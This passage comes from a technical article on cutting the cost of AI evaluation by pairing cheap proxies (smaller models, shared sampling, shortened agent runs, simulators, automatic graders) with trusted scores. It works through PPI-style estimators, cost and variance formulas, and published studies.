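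The cost ratio also depends on the benchmark. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running several frontier models through the same agent software. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, one pass cost \$1,305 with Claude 5 and \$122 with GPT-5.5, a ratio of 0.09. On SWE-bench Verified, the same two models cost \$715 and \$760, so neither would be a cheap proxy for the other. Even on GAIA, GPT-5.5 would need a correlation above 0.56 with Claude 5 to be worth using, slightly more than Wang's typical value.

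An evaluator can get the smaller model's scores for free from a public leaderboard, but this is safe only if the leaderboard publishes item-by-item scores that include the shared items. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found published scores for one DeepSeek model ranging from 40.2% to 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. If the evaluator runs the proxy on the shared items but takes its overall average from a leaderboard whose set-up shifts scores by that 25-point gap, the proxy's mean no longer cancels. With a coefficient of 0.5, the estimate would be off by about 12 points.

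### How random outputs limit the correlation

Two models can have the same success rate on every item and still have only moderately correlated scores. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time on one half of the items and 10% of the time on the other half. The success rate has a variance of 0.16 across items, and random variation between runs on the same item adds 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If the models run independently, they share only the 0.16, so their scores from single runs have a correlation of 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

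Averaging $k$ cheap runs per item reduces the proxy's luck but leaves the expensive run's luck untouched. The correlation becomes

$$\rho_k = \frac{0.16}{\sqrt{0.25\,(0.16 + 0.09/k)}}$$

Four cheap runs raise it to 0.75, and unlimited cheap runs raise it to 0.80, but four runs cost four times as much as one. The table gives the variance ratio at the best split, with the cost ratio for a single cheap run.

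| Cheap runs per item | Correlation | w = 0.05 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.75 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

If a proxy run costs a twentieth as much as an expensive run, repeating it on the same item wastes money, and four runs per item cancel almost all of the saving. At a hundredth of the cost, two to four runs per item help slightly. Repetition clearly helps only when the proxy is almost free or has already attempted every available item.

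In Wang's measurements on MATH500, a real benchmark of mathematics problems, luck typically contributed more than twice as much as the choice of items to the standard error of a difference between two models. If the rule of thumb above holds there too, items account for 50–60% of the variance of a single score. Unlimited cheap runs would then raise the correlation from 0.5 to between 0.65 and 0.71, and each expensive run would be worth at most 1.7 to 2 expensive runs used alone.

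Scores vary by chance much more on some items than on others. A pass/fail score has a variance of 0.25 if the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.01 if it is 99%. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six Qwen models 1,024 times on each of 1,418 problems. On one set of biology questions, the smallest model got each question either right every time or wrong every time. Repeating a proxy's runs on items like these gives no benefit.

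Shen and colleagues run every problem a few times, then give more runs to the less predictable ones. Compared with spreading the runs evenly, this lowered the variance of a benchmark average by about 13% at 8 runs per problem and 34% at 64. An evaluator could allocate repeated proxy runs in the same way, as long as the same allocation rule applies to items the expensive system attempts and items it doesn't.

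### Sharing random numbers between models

The limit of 0.80 in the example assumes that the two models sample independently, which they don't have to do. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler uses random numbers to choose one. One common sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

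Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the same random numbers to the samplers of two models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025). Each model still chooses every token with its usual probability, so its average score doesn't change. But when the models assign similar probabilities, they tend to choose the same token, and a lucky answer from one tends to come with a lucky answer from the other.

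One experiment used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and college computer science questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Sharing random numbers cut the number of runs needed to estimate the difference between the models' scores by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

These savings apply to the difference between two models' scores, not to one model's average, but they imply a higher correlation. If the two models' scores have equal variances, the variance of the difference is proportional to $1-\rho$. For a pair with an initial correlation of 0.5, a 40% saving would mean the correlation rose to 0.7, and a 75% saving would mean it rose to 0.875. Each expensive run could then be worth at most about 2 or 4.3 runs, respectively, up from 1.33.

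Unfortunately, the models that benefit most from the method are often too similar in price. The set of models studied included copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with its weights stored at lower precision. If such a copy ran at half the price of the original, its correlation with the original would have to exceed 0.94 for it to be worth using as a proxy. The method also needs access to the models' next-token probabilities and, in its basic form, a shared vocabulary of tokens. These requirements rule out most comparisons between different developers' models.

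Only the shared items need shared random numbers, since the expensive model never attempts the others. Each item also needs its own random seed (the number that starts the random sequence). Ali found that a model's results on different questions correlate when a whole pass uses a single seed, but not when the draws are independent. The usual standard error would then be wrong for a single-seed pass.

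Sharing random numbers is safe for average scores but can change how models rank in head-to-head comparisons. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers. The full 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit copy tied for first place when the answers were generated independently, but the full model ranked first alone when the models shared random numbers. Sharing made ties between answers more common, which changed the win rates themselves and not only their precision.

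Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, reuse whole answers rather than single tokens when they compare a model with updated versions of itself. Their sampler reuses the original model's answer for the updated model as often as the updated model's probabilities allow, and otherwise draws a new one. Identical answers cancel out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, so they don't need grading. Together, these steps cut the cost of generating and grading answers by 46–51% at the same precision.

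### Shortened runs

An agent may work on a task for hours, but the evaluator can stop it early and score what it has achieved. An advantage of this over using a smaller model is that the shortened run has the same random outcomes as the full run up to the point where it stops. It also needs no extra run on the shared items, because the evaluator can save a checkpoint partway through each full run and score that.

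This changes the budget from the previous section. The evaluator pays for $n$ full runs and for only $m-n$ short ones:

$$c\,\big(n + w(m-n)\big) = B$$

The same steps as before give the best split and its variance ratio:

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}, \qquad R = \left(\sqrt{(1-w)(1-\rho^2)} + \rho\sqrt{w}\right)^2$$

A shortened run is now worth using whenever $\rho^2 > w$. If it uses a fifth of the compute of a full run, its correlation with the full run must be above 0.45, compared with 0.75 for a separate proxy that uses the same compute.

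The checkpoint in a long run must match what a short run would have produced. If the agent knows its limit and paces itself, it may behave differently in the first tenth of a long run than in a run with a tenth of the budget. The proxy's two averages would then have different expected values, and the correction would bias the estimate. The agent should therefore receive the same information about its limit in both cases.

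The correlation between shortened and full runs depends on how many successes come early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that many now come late. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on hacking tasks. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, and Irregular limited each to 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any attempt succeeded. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

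If a task stays solved once the agent has solved it, every success in the short run is also a success in the full run. The correlation is then exactly $\rho_{max}$, where $q$ is the short run's success rate and $p$ is the full run's. For example, if the success rate is 30% at 10 million tokens and 38% at 50 million, the correlation is 0.84. If the short run costs a fifth as much as the full run, the variance ratio is 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a separate proxy with the same cost and correlation.

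But short runs save little if they miss most of the successes. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The correlation between short-run and full-run scores would then be only 0.35, and short runs would save about 2% of the budget even at a twenty-fifth of the price. If no short run succeeds, every short-run score is 0, so the scores give no information about which tasks the agent would eventually solve.

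AISI calls for ways to estimate long-run performance from shorter runs, for example by extrapolating the curve of success against budget. This extrapolation can be wrong if progress speeds up or stops, and METR's results suggest that progress does stop on some software tasks. Full runs on a random subset of the tasks would correct the error, but if the extrapolated and full-run results were only weakly correlated, the estimate would still depend mostly on the full runs. At AISI's limit, a run cost about \$10 on average, or \$2,000 for 200 runs.

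An unfinished run can be more informative if it is scored on more than whether the agent has already succeeded. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a software bug at step 23 of 45 and spent the rest of the run on further testing. An agent that keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on other agents' runs to detect such signs, and it stops a run once it can predict the outcome with high confidence.

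On SWE-bench Verified, the classifier stopped about 35% of runs and saved 26% of the steps at 95% accuracy. It changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 points on average. On the other two benchmarks, it saved 13–25% of the steps at 89–97% accuracy.

These savings come from replacing real outcomes with predicted ones, which may bias the result by an unknown amount for a new kind of agent. The evaluator could remove that bias by letting a random subset of runs finish and using the predictions as a proxy. But a proxy that saves only 26% of the steps has a cost ratio of 0.74. Even if its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real outcomes, the variance ratio would be 0.95, and the saving would fall from 26% to about 5%.

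### Simulators for robots and cars

Robot trials take time and often need someone to reset the scene, so robotics researchers have tried the multi-fidelity design on hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, estimates that measuring a single success rate with a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 100 real trials. Thousands of simulated trials are practical once the simulator is built.

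In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. For control, the arm ran either a diffusion policy trained on a single task or π0, a general-purpose robot model. They photographed about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and turned the photographs into 3D models. Each estimate combined 60 paired real and simulated results with hundreds of additional simulations.

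In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, a simulator rebuilt scenes from the sensor logs of real drives. They also used a simulation in which the other vehicles follow fixed paths as a proxy for one in which those vehicles react, which takes more compute.

| What the study measured | Expensive runs | Additional cheap runs | Correlation | Expensive runs saved |
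|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Simulated car near long vehicles, average position error | 350 | 1,669 | 0.79 | 51% |
| Robot arm with the diffusion policy | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm with π0, four starting positions | 60 | about 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | under 1% |
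| Robot arm with π0, three starting positions | 60 | not stated | −0.05 | none |

The driving result is by far the best. The 138 real drives were as informative as 807 would have been without simulation. At a correlation of 0.995, each real drive could be worth at most about 100, so the number of simulated drives limited this estimate, not the quality of the simulator. The choice of measurement also helps, because the distance to the nearest vehicle is continuous and depends heavily on the scene, which the simulator copies.

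The robot arm evaluation saved fewer real trials than its correlations would allow. By the variance formula, 60 real results and 700 additional simulations at a correlation of 0.72 could save 48%. Badithela and colleagues fixed the coefficient at 1 and used confidence intervals that remain valid for any number of trials. Both choices probably reduced precision, but the intervals are more reliable. In a test between two simulators, where they could check the answer, the intervals from Sim2Val's method contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

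Badithela and colleagues warn that one real trial and one simulated trial from the same starting position are unlikely to correlate strongly, because their control program is random. To reduce the effect of this randomness, they gave both trials the same random seed and matched each real trial with the average of 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions near its starting position. For the diffusion policy they also averaged five real trials per object, so the 60 results in the table come from 300 real trials.

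The two π0 rows show how much the correlation depends on the choice of items. Both used the same robot, simulator and control program. The fourth starting position was harder than the others in reality and in simulation, and this difference produced most of the correlation. With that position removed, the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences among the others. A correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard items may therefore disappear on a set of similar ones. The same applies when the cheap evaluation uses a smaller model.

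As the previous section explained, the real objects should be a random subset of all the simulated ones. This holds only approximately in this study, because most of the simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The researchers removed types of object that had no real counterpart, but if the remaining objects are still easier or harder to pick up than the real ones, the correction adds that difference to the estimate.

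When the raw correlation is low, a learned correction can sometimes raise it. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, and the variance fell by only 6%. They say that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but a 6% drop in variance corresponds to only about 6% more.

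Sometimes the same scene can't be set up both in simulation and in the real world. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a robot arm that stacks blocks, but they couldn't measure exactly where the real blocks were. They trained a model to predict success from a photograph of the starting position, first on 5,000 simulated trials and then on 100 real ones. Its predictions for 200 more photographs of real blocks served as the cheap evaluation, and using them consistently reduced the variance of the estimated success rate. In a driving test, data from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%.

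The trials in all these studies were fairly short. In longer trials, a real robot and its simulated copy diverge even if they start in the same position with the same random numbers, and one may finish while the other continues. Liu and colleagues therefore reset the simulator to the real robot's recorded state at regular intervals. This preserves the correlation, but the paired simulations then pass through different states from the unpaired ones. Their averages no longer have the same expected value, so the correction can bias the estimate.

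## Cheap graders checked against trusted ones

A cheap grader scores the same runs as the trusted one, so random variation between runs doesn't limit its usefulness as it does for a smaller model or a simulator. In the usual design, a language model grades every run and a person grades a random subset. Much of the research on this design is called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) because it treats the cheap scores as predictions of the trusted ones.

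### PPI and PPI++

Suppose the trusted grader has scored $n$ runs, and another $N$ runs have only cheap scores. Let $\bar h_n$ and $\bar\ell_n$ be the trusted and cheap averages on the first set, and $\bar\ell_N$ the cheap average on the second. The PPI estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \bar\ell_N + (\bar h_n - \bar\ell_n)$$

The first term is the success rate according to the cheap grader, and the bracket corrects it by the average gap between the two graders. For example, suppose the trusted grader passes 62% of 200 runs, while the cheap grader passes 70% of those runs and 66% of another 1,800. The cheap grader's pass rate was 8 points too high on the shared runs, so we subtract 8 points from 66% to get an estimate of 58%.

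PPI always applies the cheap scores at full strength, which can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar\ell_N - \bar\ell_n)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap grader. This is almost the two-level estimator, $\bar h_n + \alpha(\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n)$. The only difference is that $\bar\ell_m$ averages the cheap scores over all $m = n + N$ runs, whereas $\bar\ell_N$ leaves out the shared ones. Since

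$$\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n = \frac{n\bar\ell_n + N\bar\ell_N}{n+N} - \bar\ell_n = \frac{\bar\ell_N - \bar\ell_n}{1 + n/N}$$

the two estimates are identical when $\lambda = \alpha/(1+n/N)$. The table matches the remaining terms.

| PPI++ | Two-level estimator |
|---|---|
| label $Y$ | high-fidelity score |
| prediction $f(X)$ | low-fidelity score |
| $n$ labelled examples | $n$ items scored both ways |
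| $N$ unlabelled examples | $m-n$ items with only a cheap score |
| best $\lambda = \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$ | best $\alpha = \rho\,\dfrac{\sigma_{hi}}{\sigma_{lo}} = \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$ |

In the example, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.72. The cheap grader averages 66.4% over all 2,000 runs, so the two-level estimate is 62 − 0.8 × 3.6, or 59.1%. PPI++ gives 62 − 0.72 × 4, which is also 59.1%.

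The weight matters most when the cheap scores are mediocre. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic simulated predictions that equalled the true value plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true values do, the variance formula shows that PPI has the same variance as the trusted scores alone, while a weight of about 0.5 halves it. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true values, PPI has four times the variance of the trusted scores alone, while a weight of about 0.2 gives a variance one-fifth lower than theirs.

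The two methods make different assumptions about money. PPI++ takes both sets of scores as given and is designed to produce the narrowest confidence interval they allow. The cheap scores then cost nothing extra, which is why, in large samples, PPI++ never does worse than the trusted scores alone. In multi-fidelity estimation, the cheap scores come out of the same budget, so the same estimator can do worse than spending the whole budget on trusted scores.

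PPI++ can also estimate quantities other than averages, such as regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals rely on large samples, so they are less reliable when people have graded only a few dozen runs. MultiPPI extends the approach to several cheap graders at once.

### The cost of generating the runs

A cheap grader needs something to grade. If the evaluator has to generate new runs for it, the generation cost enters both sides of the cost ratio:

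$$w = \frac{\text{generation} + \text{cheap grading}}{\text{generation} + \text{trusted grading}}$$

Suppose a run costs \$1 to generate, \$4 for a person to grade and \$0.05 for a program to grade. Automatic grading costs 1/80 as much as human grading, but $w$ includes the cost of generation, so it is 1.05/5, or 0.21. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the best split gives a variance ratio of about 0.93, a saving of just 7%.

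That figure is slightly too pessimistic, because the formula charges each shared item for two separate runs. Here both graders read the same transcript (the record of a run), so the evaluator pays for generation only once. If $g$, $a$ and $t$ are the costs of generation, automatic grading and trusted grading, the budget is

$$B = (g+a)\,m + t\,n$$

and the same minimisation as before gives

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{t}{g+a}}, \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sqrt{t\,(1-\rho^2)} + \rho\sqrt{g+a}\right)^2}{g+t}$$

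The variance ratio is now 0.82. With \$1,000, the evaluator could generate 200 runs and have a person grade them all. The better plan is to generate 388 runs, grade them all automatically and have a person grade 148 of them.

If the transcripts already exist, neither cost includes generation. The cost ratio falls to 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the variance ratio to about 0.48, so the same grader with the same correlation saves 52% of the budget instead of 18%. This applies when an evaluator regrades old runs against a new standard or samples from a deployed system's logs.

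Even a perfect proxy can't bring the variance ratio below $w$, so the cost of generation sets a floor. The table shows how quickly that floor rises as generation gets more expensive, with grading prices held at \$4 and \$0.05. A dash means that the cheap grader isn't worth using.

| Generation cost per run | R at ρ = 0.5 | R at ρ = 0.8 | R at ρ = 0.95 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 (transcripts exist) | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
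| \$0.10 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| \$1 | – | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| \$4 | – | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| \$10 | – | – | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Chat answers cost a few cents to generate, so they belong near the top of the table, while long agent runs belong near the bottom. At PaperBench's prices, generating a replication attempt costs about \$400, and grading it costs \$830 with o1 or \$66 with o3-mini. If the two graders' scores correlated at 0.9, using o3-mini as the cheap grader would save 17% of the cost of generating and grading new attempts, and 52% of the cost of regrading existing ones.

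### How well automatic graders predict human votes

These examples assume correlations of 0.8 or more, but measured correlations with human preferences are much lower. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) tested the design on head-to-head comparisons, in which a person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A win for the first model scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average over prompts is that model's win rate.

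They used the two-level estimator and estimated its coefficient from the human votes. The automatic graders were GPT-4 and three reward models, which are small models trained to give higher scores, called rewards, to answers people prefer. A formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability that the first one wins.

The researchers used two public collections of human votes, about 33,000 from Chatbot Arena and 3,360 from MT-Bench. For each pair of models with at least 100 votes, they measured the squared correlation between human and automatic preferences. If automatic scores are free and there are plenty of comparisons, the squared correlation is also the share of human votes that the method saves. The table gives the average over pairs, with the corresponding correlation in brackets.

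| Automatic grader | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% (0.35) | 11.9% (0.34) |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% (0.35) | 9.6% (0.31) |
| GRM, 2 billion | 10.6% (0.33) | 5.7% (0.24) |
| GRM, fine-tuned | 17.1% (0.41) | 10.9% (0.33) |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 8.3% (0.29) | 7.5% (0.27) |
| Skywork, fine-tuned | 24.8% (0.50) | 12.6% (0.35) |

Fine-tuning here means training the grader further on the benchmark's existing human votes. To simulate a new model, Zhou and colleagues left out all the votes on one model, fine-tuned the grader on the rest, and tested it on comparisons involving the omitted model. On Chatbot Arena, this tripled Skywork's saving and made it much larger than GPT-4's. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the evaluator has thousands of old votes and expects to test several more models.

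They also checked the predicted savings by redrawing the votes 1,000 times. The actual errors matched the predictions almost exactly, and reusing the same votes to estimate the coefficient caused negligible bias. The automatic graders were far less reliable on their own. Even GPT-4's win rates had large errors that more comparisons didn't remove.

These percentages measure savings in human votes, not money. If each vote costs \$4 and each automatic score costs \$0.05, with the answers already generated, the 12.2% saving would shrink to about 5% of the budget, and the 24.8% saving to about 15%. The savings are probably limited in part because one person's choice between two decent answers depends somewhat on taste, which no grader can predict.

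Correlations between two automatic graders are only slightly higher than those between an automatic grader and human voters. When GPT-4 replaced the human voters, the off-the-shelf reward models reduced the number of GPT-4 judgments needed by 13.5% to 22.8%.

### Deciding run by run whether to buy the trusted score

So far, people have graded a random subset of runs, with every run equally likely to be chosen. An evaluator might do better by sending people the runs that the cheap grader is likely to misjudge. Favoring those runs would bias an unweighted average, but weighting can remove the bias.

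*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues combine a weak and a strong rater, gives each run its own probability $\pi_i$ of receiving a trusted score. The estimate over $m$ runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\ell_i + \frac{I_i}{\pi_i}\,(h_i - \ell_i)\right]$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the evaluator buys the trusted score and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi_i$ keeps the estimate unbiased. If similar runs have a one-in-five chance of selection, each one selected stands for five.

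The best probability $\pi_i$ of sending a run to the trusted grader depends on $u_i$, the expected squared difference between the two graders' scores on that run. Raising $\pi_i$ reduces the run's contribution to the variance, which is proportional to $u_i/\pi_i$, but raises the expected cost in proportion to $\pi_i$. The best compromise makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{u_i}$, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a run with four times the expected squared difference is twice as likely to go to the trusted grader.

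How much this helps depends on how unevenly the errors are spread. For existing transcripts, and as long as no probability reaches 1, the variance ratios are

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \left(\sqrt{w\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[u]}{\sigma_{hi}^2}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u]}}{\sigma_{hi}}\right)^2, \qquad R_{\text{by run}} = \left(\sqrt{w\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[u]}{\sigma_{hi}^2}\right)} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{u}]}{\sigma_{hi}}\right)^2$$

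The two differ only in whether the square root comes before or after averaging. If $u$ is the same for every run, they are equal, so choosing run by run has no advantage.

Suppose a system passes half of its runs, and the cheap grader gives an accurate probability of a pass for each run. Its verdict has a 99% chance of being correct on half of the runs and an 80% chance on the other half. At the grading prices above, a fixed rate would send 8% of all runs to a person, giving a variance ratio of 0.45. Setting the rate separately for each run would send 3% of the first half and 11% of the second, giving a ratio of 0.35.

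In a more extreme case, suppose the cheap grader gives only pass/fail verdicts and is wrong on 10% of the runs. Even if its scores were free, a fixed rate with a coefficient of 1 could not lower the variance ratio below 0.40. An evaluator who knew which 10% were wrong could buy trusted scores only for those and reach a ratio of 0.10. Real graders fall between these two cases because they give some indication of which verdicts are doubtful.

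Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The strong rater was a majority vote of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person. The weak rater was Gemma 3 4B, a small model fine-tuned to predict Gemini's choices. They estimated $u$ from Gemma's own stated probabilities. With settings carried over from comparisons between other models, deciding run by run whether to get a strong rating needed about 40% of the strong-only budget to reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points. That target is loose, since 100 strong ratings are always enough to reach it.

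Most of the improvement on these comparisons came from combining the two raters, and a fixed rate did nearly as well. The gap widened when the researchers kept only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. The gap was small again on a question-answering dataset with human labels. Without settings from other models, the evaluator had to collect strong ratings for the first 200 examples to estimate those settings, and the later savings were smaller. An idealised version that used the weak rater's true errors often did much better, so poor estimates of uncertainty were a large part of the problem.

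Confident mistakes by the cheap grader are the main danger. If a run had a 3% chance of selection and the trusted grader disagrees with the cheap one, that disagreement counts about 33 times. The estimate remains unbiased, but a few such runs can make it noisier than selecting runs at a fixed rate would.

### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

*Stratification* is a simpler way to use cheap scores when choosing runs. The evaluator sorts the runs by cheap score, divides them into ten groups of similar size, has people grade the same fraction of each group, and averages the groups' mean human scores, weighted by group size. This needs no coefficient because the cheap scores affect only which runs people grade.

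Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, asked how much correction adds to stratification. They used three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, all with complete human labels, so they could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them according to each method, and compare the estimate with the true average. The table shows the reductions in mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) on the preference data.

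| Use of the cheap scores | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Correction alone | 5–38% |
| Ten groups alone | 7–38% |
| Best possible linear correction on top of ten groups | a further 1–3.5% |

Across all the data, including the 19 systems, the further reduction was at most 5.3%, because the two methods largely use the same information. Correction adjusts for a sample whose cheap scores happen to be too high or too low, but their average can't be far off if each group is sampled in proportion to its size. The cheap scores are also nearly equal within a group, so they are little help in predicting which of its runs people would rate higher.

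Even that small gain requires the evaluator to know the best coefficients. When Liu, Zou and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each group, the error on the preference data rose by 3–9%. Using too many groups can also make the estimate worse. With 100 labels on one dataset, dividing each of four kinds of task into ten groups left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each. Using five groups per task gave a better estimate.

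Grading more answers from some groups than from others had larger effects, both good and bad. The researchers used the automatic grader's probabilities to predict which groups' human scores would vary most, and assigned more human labels to those groups. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by almost half in the best case, but raised it by 72% in the worst. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the highest-scoring group were close to 1, so the method cut that group's share from 25 labels to 5. People had approved only 77% of those answers, so the group needed many more labels than it received.

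The comparison also casts doubt on some of the savings reported for run-by-run selection. RobustASI, one such method, beat an otherwise identical procedure with uniform selection for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat plain stratification for only four. An evaluator should therefore compare any elaborate design with a stratified sample that uses the same cheap scores, and count every label used in a pilot.

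A lower error for each system doesn't guarantee a better choice between systems or a valid confidence interval. With 250 labels per system, the uneven allocation improved most of the individual estimates but picked the true best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for equal fractions. One design that used a pilot to set the group sizes had lower errors for 17 systems than its counterpart without a pilot, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

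### Why a weaker grader can at most double the labels

Each of these methods depends on how well the cheap grader predicts the trusted one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this for new models that are better than the models grading them. Let $p$ be the system's true success rate, and $A$ the rate at which the cheap grader's pass/fail verdicts agree with the trusted ones. The theorem assumes

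$$0.5 \le A \le p$$

and concludes that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. By the earlier ceiling of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, each trusted score is then worth at most two.

The assumption is meant for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For example, if a grading model has to work out the answers to true/false questions itself, its grades match those from the answer key exactly as often as its own answers are right. If the new system is right more often than the grader, $A$ is below $p$.

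The first of the proof's two parts shows that, for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight when both use the same randomly sampled scores. This is because the variance of PPI++ equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. The gain from any such method therefore can't exceed $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

The second part limits the correlation. Replace each cheap verdict with $c$, the actual share of runs with that verdict that the trusted grader passes. The variance that the cheap grader leaves unexplained is the average of $c(1-c)$, so

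$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{p(1-p)}$$

If a grader passed each run at random with probability $c$, it would disagree with the trusted grader at a rate of $2c(1-c)$. Dorner and colleagues show that under their assumption the average of this rate is at least $1-p$, the system's own failure rate. The numerator is therefore at least $(1-p)/2$, which gives

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \frac{1}{2p} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

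A high agreement rate doesn't even guarantee a gain of that size. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three cheap graders each agree with the trusted grader on 90% of the answers. How useful each cheap grader is depends on which 100 answers it misjudges.

| The cheap grader's 100 mistakes | Correlation | Most that a trusted score can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| rejects 100 correct answers | 0.67 | 1.8 |
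| rejects 50 correct answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| accepts all 100 wrong answers | none | 1 |

The third grader passes everything, so its scores contain no information, yet it reaches 90% agreement. The theorem therefore assumes, in effect, that the grader agrees no more often than one that passes every answer. Swapping "pass" and "fail" leaves the correlation unchanged, so the bound also covers a grader that agrees no more often than one that fails every answer. For a harmful behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, the bound covers any grader with an agreement rate between 50% and 98%.

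In experiments, the gains were usually well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues had leading models of 2024 grade one another on MMLU, using the grading model's own answers in place of the answer key. With the grader's labels added, each trusted label was worth less than two trusted labels alone, except when the strongest models graded the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader and experts as the trusted source, some values came close to two but none exceeded it. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects changed little. Even when Claude graded the weaker GPT-4, the value exceeded two in only six subjects.

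If the grader makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system does, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the bound of two no longer applies and the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. A grader with a quarter of the system's error rate could make each trusted score worth up to eight used alone. Such accuracy is most plausible when checking a task is much easier than doing it, when there is enough data to train a specialised grader, or when the system under test is weak. The actual gain can be far below the limit. Suppose a system succeeds on half of its runs and the cheap grader agrees with 85% of the trusted verdicts. If the grader's mistakes split evenly between false passes and false failures, the correlation is 0.7 and each trusted score is worth slightly less than two, even though the bound of two does not apply.

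Graded scores, such as a probability instead of a pass or fail, help because they separate confident verdicts from doubtful ones. The bound still applies unless their expected agreement with the trusted grader, after recalibration, exceeds the system's success rate. On MMLU, using the probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B consistently increased the value of a trusted label. That value rose slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

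The limit is stricter when cheap scores cost money. With the grading prices from the earlier example and a squared correlation of 0.5, the highest the bound allows, the evaluator would save 38% of the budget when grading existing transcripts. If each run also cost \$1 to generate, the evaluator would save only 9%.

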